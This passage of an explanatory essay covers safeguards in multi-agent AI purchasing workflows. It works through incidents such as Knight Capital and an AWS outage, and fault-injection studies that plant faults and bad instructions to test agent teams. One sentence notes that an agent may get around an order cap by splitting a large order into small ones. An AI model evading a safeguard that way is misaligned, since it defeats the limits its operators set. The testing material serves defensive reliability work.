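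None of these experiments tested a full ladder of modes, or an order to a real supplier that had already bought material. A company can fill part of this gap with its own tests. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends simulating broken tools, lost messages between agents, and changes in the business, such as a supplier that rejects an order. The business changes are the easiest to overlook because every component may appear to be working while the result is wrong.

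### The misread order, replayed

Suppose the parts maker has adopted this design, but the first agent still reads "1,200.0" as 12,000 and no check compares the two figures. The second agent requests 11,700 blanks. The order exceeds the cap of 2,700, so the program holds it and sends the salesperson a question with a copy of the email. Getting the answer costs $20 and takes a day. The other orders go out as usual, and the forge receives a corrected order for 900 blanks.

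The salesperson might approve the order without reading the email. The order then waits another day before going to the forge. Meanwhile, the bicycle maker receives a confirmation for 12,000 levers. If it replies that it wanted 1,200, a buyer deletes the purchase order and corrects the records. If the buyer's time costs $40, the error has now cost $60 in total.

If the bicycle maker doesn't reply, the order reaches the forge, and the costs then depend on how much of the order the forge has completed. The table uses the earlier prices and assumes that the forge first makes the 900 blanks the parts maker needs, then 1,000 surplus blanks a day.

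| When somebody notices | What the firms can still do | Combined loss | Parts maker's loss if the order binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forge buys metal | Reduce the order to 900 | $0 | $5,400 |
| After it buys metal | Resell the surplus aluminium | $2,160 | $7,560 |
| After three days of surplus production | Stop the machines and resell the remaining aluminium | $9,060 | $14,460 |
| After it makes all the blanks | Sell 10,800 blanks as scrap | $27,000 | $32,400 |

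These losses come on top of about $60 in staff time. Once the forge has bought the metal, cancelling the order can't put the two firms back where they started, so the compensating action should be the cheapest way forward. If the parts maker will need 2,700 blanks over the next three months, the forge could keep enough aluminium for those and resell the rest. The combined loss would fall from $2,160 to $1,620, plus the cost of storage.

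Speed matters even more once production begins, because each day turns resaleable metal into scrap and costs the two firms another $2,300. The parts maker's agent should be able to send an agreed "stop work" message at once, before the firms decide who pays. If the firms had agreed that a person must confirm unusually large orders, the parts maker would have had a last chance to correct the quantity before the forge bought metal.

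The wrong order has reached a supplier, so the parts maker's other purchases move to the fixed reorder rule. The company's records show which open orders the first agent read from spreadsheets, and a buyer checks those against the original emails before the forge or any other supplier proceeds with them. An engineer then sets up a conventional program to read quantities instead of the agent and tests it on old emails, including some with "1,200.0". If the program reads them correctly and the agent completes its trial, the agent can start buying small quantities again.

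## Can the safeguards themselves fail?

In the replayed order, a question to the salesperson kept the cost of a tenfold error down to $20. But every safeguard also adds a part to the workflow, and two that each work correctly can cause trouble together. Suppose the bicycle maker really needs 4,000 levers. The cap holds the order for blanks for a day while the salesperson checks it. The buying agent waits only an hour for a supplier's reply, so it treats the silence as a refusal and tries a second forge. The cap holds that order too. The salesperson is asked about both orders and, because the job is genuine, approves both, so the parts maker buys its blanks twice. A unique key on each order doesn't prevent this, because the two orders go to different companies.

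### Do more safeguards make a system safer?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards to some systems can create new kinds of accident. He developed the argument after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Two features make a system vulnerable. One is interactive complexity, which means that separate faults can combine in ways nobody planned for. The other is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to understand a fault before it spreads. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

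Each new safeguard might interact with those already in place. A system with n safeguards has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five safeguards form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Somebody has to find the pairs that interact, even though most never will.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of reporting small mistakes. On a carrier, the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, calls Perrow's theory the more pessimistic of the two because it predicts a major accident in some settings whatever precautions people take.

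Agent chains have features that fit each view. The forge's agent can accept an order within seconds, which is tight coupling. Several agents read the same database, and any of them may respond to a blocked order in a way no engineer foresaw, which is interactive complexity. But a company can also rehearse a purchase thousands of times without danger, keep a full record of each attempt, and let most orders wait. It lacks the carrier's experienced crew, though, because an agent won't remember last month's near miss unless somebody adds it to the agent's instructions or records.

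The two views can be reconciled. Perrow himself thought that better organisation and technical improvements had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The parts maker can do the same by holding unusual orders for a day and keeping its chain short. A safeguard that adds time is therefore less likely to backfire than one that adds another agent, as long as the rest of the workflow accounts for the delay.

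### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case for $12 million (SEC, 2013) and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

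Knight had written new code for the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused an old switch, which on the eighth server still activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. As a result, when customers' orders arrived, the eighth server kept trading after it had filled them. The eight servers made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

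Knight had several safeguards, and none of them stopped the losses:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Warning emails | Staff received 97 before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them |
| Cap on prices | It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nothing connected the limit to the program that sent the orders |
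| Risk monitor | It relied on people watching it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| Removing the new code | The old code then ran on all eight servers |

The last row is the attempted fix. The technicians restored the previous version, which is a normal response when new software misbehaves. This removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so incoming orders activated Power Peg there as well. The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss came from this step.

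Knight had already lost almost $7.5 million because of a disaster recovery exercise. The company used test data for the exercise, which took place over a weekend in October 2011, and one trading desk was still using that data when it began quoting prices to the market on Monday morning. Knight then fixed that system, but according to the SEC it didn't consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

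### Amazon's long recovery

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began in software meant to keep a service available. Many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on DynamoDB, a database. Programs reach it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. One piece of software regularly planned which machines the name should lead to. Three independent copies of another applied those plans, so that the work would continue if one copy failed.

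One copy became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan, and the slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy then ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database. None of the copies could repair the system after the deletion, so engineers had to correct it by hand. The spare copies, the check and the clean-up were all sensible precautions, and the outage came from how they interacted.

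Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to register them all again. There were so many that registrations expired before they were complete and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it, and eventually cut the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

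A backlog of network settings then built up. New machines went into service before their connections were ready, so automatic health checks kept failing even where the equipment was sound. These failures triggered a safeguard that took working capacity out of use until engineers switched the safeguard off.

The outage also kept legitimate customers out of Amazon's support site. Amazon had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond successfully. During the outage the system returned invalid answers, which did not trigger the bypass.

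### What carries over to agents?

Three of these mechanisms don't depend on the kind of software. A check can go out of date before somebody acts on it. If the parts maker checks its stock on Monday and holds the order until Tuesday, a delivery in between makes the quantity wrong. The program should check again just before it releases the order. A fallback that starts when an answer is missing may fail to catch a wrong one. This happened at the support site, and it happens when an ordinary circuit breaker receives a hallucination. Finally, restarting a workflow can release days of held work at once.

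Agents are safer than conventional software in some ways and riskier in others. Knight's software made millions of trades before anyone could stop it, while the parts maker sends 40 purchase orders a day. Conventional code repeats its mistakes, so engineers can reproduce a fault and confirm that they have fixed it. An agent may not make the same error twice, and it may find a way around a block, such as by splitting a large order into small ones. But an agent might query an odd instruction, which Power Peg could not do. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that systems of language-model agents were more reliable than systems of traditional agents in several network arrangements. It drew on the study of Byzantine faults, in which some members of a system may send false or contradictory messages. Neither Knight nor AWS attributed its failure to a language model, so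 although the two cases are good evidence about safeguards, they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### Three ways a purchasing safeguard could backfire

A cap can block an order that a company urgently needs. Suppose a fire closes a rival's factory, and the bicycle maker asks the parts maker for 4,000 levers. The cap holds the order for blanks on Friday afternoon, and the salesperson who can approve it is away until Monday. By then the forge has promised its spare capacity to another customer. This example is inferred. Long and colleagues' simulation did not include such surprises, because customer demand was known in advance. A company can reduce the risk by naming a second person who can approve a held order at any hour.

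A fallback rule's settings can be out of date. Suppose the parts maker used 200 blanks a week when it wrote its reorder rule, and the forge takes six weeks to deliver. The rule therefore orders more when stock falls to 1,200. If the company now uses 300 a week, 1,200 blanks last only four weeks, and production stops for two. No experiment or incident described here involves a purchasing rule that failed this way, but Knight's losses show that old code and old test data can reach a live system and cost a great deal.

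The third danger arises when many firms become cautious at the same time. Suppose ten customers each order 200 blanks a week from the same forge. All ten use the same language model, and a faulty update makes them stop ordering for two weeks. When they resume, each orders its usual 200 blanks plus the 400 it missed.

| Week | Orders if nobody pauses | If two firms pause | If all ten pause |
|---|---|---|---|
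| 1 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If each firm also keeps an extra week's stock, the peak rises to 8,000. A forge that mistakes this for new demand will pass an even larger swing to its metal supplier. Each customer's fallback is prudent, but together the fallbacks send a demand shock upstream.

Parts of this scenario are well supported. Experiments have shown the bullwhip effect with people and with agents, AWS has documented what happens when too many machines recover at once, and models from different companies share many errors. That these would combine this way is an inference, and its likelihood depends on how many of a supplier's customers rely on the same model. The remedy is similar to how Amazon's engineers limited incoming work. If the ten firms spread their missed orders over four weeks, the peak falls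 from 6,000 to 3,000. The forge is best placed to arrange this because it can see all ten customers.

### Testing by causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system responds. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, used it on teams of agents, with 15 kinds of fault:

| Where the fault lies | Kinds of fault | How the researchers caused it |
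|---|---|---|
| Inside one agent (8) | An impossible plan, missing information, lost memory, too little usable context, a hallucination, the wrong tool, a wrong value, a badly formatted value | They rewrote the agent's output or cut its history |
| In roles and instructions (4) | Confused roles, blind trust, contradictory instructions, vague instructions | They changed the prompts |
| In message delivery (3) | Loops, floods of copies, messages to the wrong agents | They rerouted messages |

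The tests covered three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of stages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty work back for correction. In Camel, two agents work together on simulated online shopping. The robustness score is the share of tasks that a system completed normally and could still complete with the fault. The ranges below cover both models.

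| Fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (iterative) |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

In the blind-trust test mentioned earlier, GPT-5 followed a bad instruction more strictly than DeepSeek-V3. In Table-Critic, the instruction was one sentence in the judge's prompt, and with GPT-5 it usually stopped the correction loop from starting, even though that safeguard was still in place. However, GPT-5 coped better than DeepSeek-V3 with hallucinations planted in MetaGPT, at 45 per cent against 23 per cent.

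The comparison between linear and iterative designs is weaker than the table suggests. MetaGPT wrote code while Table-Critic read tables, so the tasks differed as well as the designs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that three systems with artificial faults can't show that loops are generally preferable. Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once. Camel completed 38 per cent of its tasks with GPT-5 when no faults were introduced, so some of those successes might not have recurred in a second run, even without a fault.

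Zhou, Zhang and colleagues dealt with both problems in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). They ran the same 100 tasks in three arrangements of agents, repeated each case three times, and matched runs with a fault to runs without one. In one arrangement, the worker agent's evidence reached the final decision by two routes. After a fault, this arrangement succeeded in 53 per cent of runs, compared with about 3 per cent for the two arrangements with a single route. The second route helped only if the fault struck after the worker had produced the evidence. If the worker never received its request, it had no evidence to send by either route. The scoring was strict, and a run with the right answer could count as a failure if the supporting evidence was missing.

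In their recovery tests, a check rejected corrupt evidence and asked for it again. With a single route, this rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the same fault also corrupted the replacement. Adding a second route rescued those runs too, but not when the fault reached that route as well.

The two studies seem to differ on faulty messages because they tested different faults. Jia and colleagues found repeated and misdirected messages almost harmless in MetaGPT, with scores above 93 per cent, because ordinary code filtered them out. Filtering can't supply information that never arrived, and in Zhou and colleagues' study, 80 per cent of runs with lost, delayed or altered messages failed.

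### A test plan for the parts maker

The company should first run identical cases many times and record the worst cost as well as the mean. Suppose one design checks every large order by hand and always costs $400. Another costs $50 but loses $32,400 once in 100 orders. Its average cost is about $374, slightly lower than the first design's, but its worst case is 81 times as expensive. Thirty runs would miss the failure about 74 per cent of the time, and the design would then appear to cost $50. As with the trial orders, about 300 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

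The next step is to plant silent errors as well as crashes. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 21 per cent of the failures with complete records raised no immediate alarm, and the share was 76 per cent when a message arrived in valid form but with some of its content missing. The parts maker could plant a wrong quantity, remove a delivery date, or substitute last year's price list. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using the 14 failure types in Cemri and colleagues' classification as a checklist, so that the tests also cover faults that engineers might not think of.

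Testers need to check each handoff as well as the final order. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, every run with two routes succeeded, yet in 97 per cent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can help. It injects faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, and produces matching records of the normal and faulty runs, but engineers still have to compare the records themselves.

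The fallback needs its own drills. For one week, the parts maker could let its reorder rule and its buyers handle all purchasing, then practise returning to normal with several days of held orders waiting. AWS plans similar tests of its server-recovery process. Some drills should disable the recovery path too, for example by making the salesperson unavailable. Knight's experience in 2011 is a reason to mark every test order, block marked orders from reaching suppliers, and confirm afterwards that no test data remains in use.

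AWS recommends turning each real incident into a permanent test, running all the tests before every change to an agent, and reviewing them every quarter.

### When is a gate worth its cost?

Safeguards take time and money even when nothing goes wrong. A held order arrives later, and a model that checks another model's work uses computing time. An extra week's stock of 200 blanks at $4 each ties up $800. If money and storage cost 10 per cent a year, holding that stock costs $80 a year, which is cheap if a wrongly blocked order then does no harm for a week. Bread kept for a week would be worthless. Needless questions take up staff time and, as the experiments on approval suggest, may make people less careful with the next question.

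For a single gate, we can compare the average benefit and cost per order. The gate pays for itself when

e × s × L > c + (1 − e) × a × h

Here e is the share of orders that are wrong, s is the share of those errors that the gate catches, and L is the loss avoided by each catch, minus the cost of correcting the order. The cost of running the check is c, the share of correct orders it flags by mistake is a, and the cost of each false alarm is h.

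Suppose one order in 200 is wrong, the gate catches 80 per cent of the errors, and each catch saves $2,000 on average. The check costs 50 cents, and it flags 3 per cent of correct orders at $20 each. The benefit is 0.005 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $8 per order, and the cost is about $1.10. At 10,000 orders a year, the company gains roughly $69,000. (All the figures are invented.)

| Change | Benefit per order | Cost per order | Does the gate pay? |
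|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.00 | $1.10 | Yes |
| One false alarm in 100 delays an urgent order and costs $5,000 | $8.00 | $2.59 | Yes |
| Agents make a tenth as many errors | $0.80 | $1.10 | No |
| A second gate catches 80% of what the first missed | $1.60 | $1.10 | Yes |
| A second gate with similar blind spots catches 10% of what the first missed | $0.20 | $1.10 | No |

With the original figures, the gate breaks even when about one order in 1,450 is wrong. A gate can therefore become uneconomic if the agents improve or if an earlier gate already catches many of the same errors. The company can also apply the gate only to orders with enough money at risk. An order for 30 blanks puts at most $120 at risk, so the benefit of checking it is 48 cents, which is less than the check costs. For an order of 11,700 blanks, with $32,400 at risk, the benefit is about $130.

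The overhead of checking also depends on the design. In Zhou and colleagues' tests without faults, refetching the evidence only when a check failed used 13 to 15 per cent fewer network requests than refetching it every time, with no change in the success rate.

An average can mislead when a single loss could ruin the company. Knight's loss left it short of the capital regulators required, and no saving on routine orders would have made up for that. A firm facing such a loss should keep the gate even if the formula slightly favors removing it.

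The formula also counts only the losses of the company that pays for the gate. If the mistaken order for blanks doesn't bind the parts maker, the forge could lose $27,000 and the parts maker nothing, so the formula would assign no value to a gate at the parts maker. The two firms could share the gate's cost, or the forge could install its own check before it buys metal.
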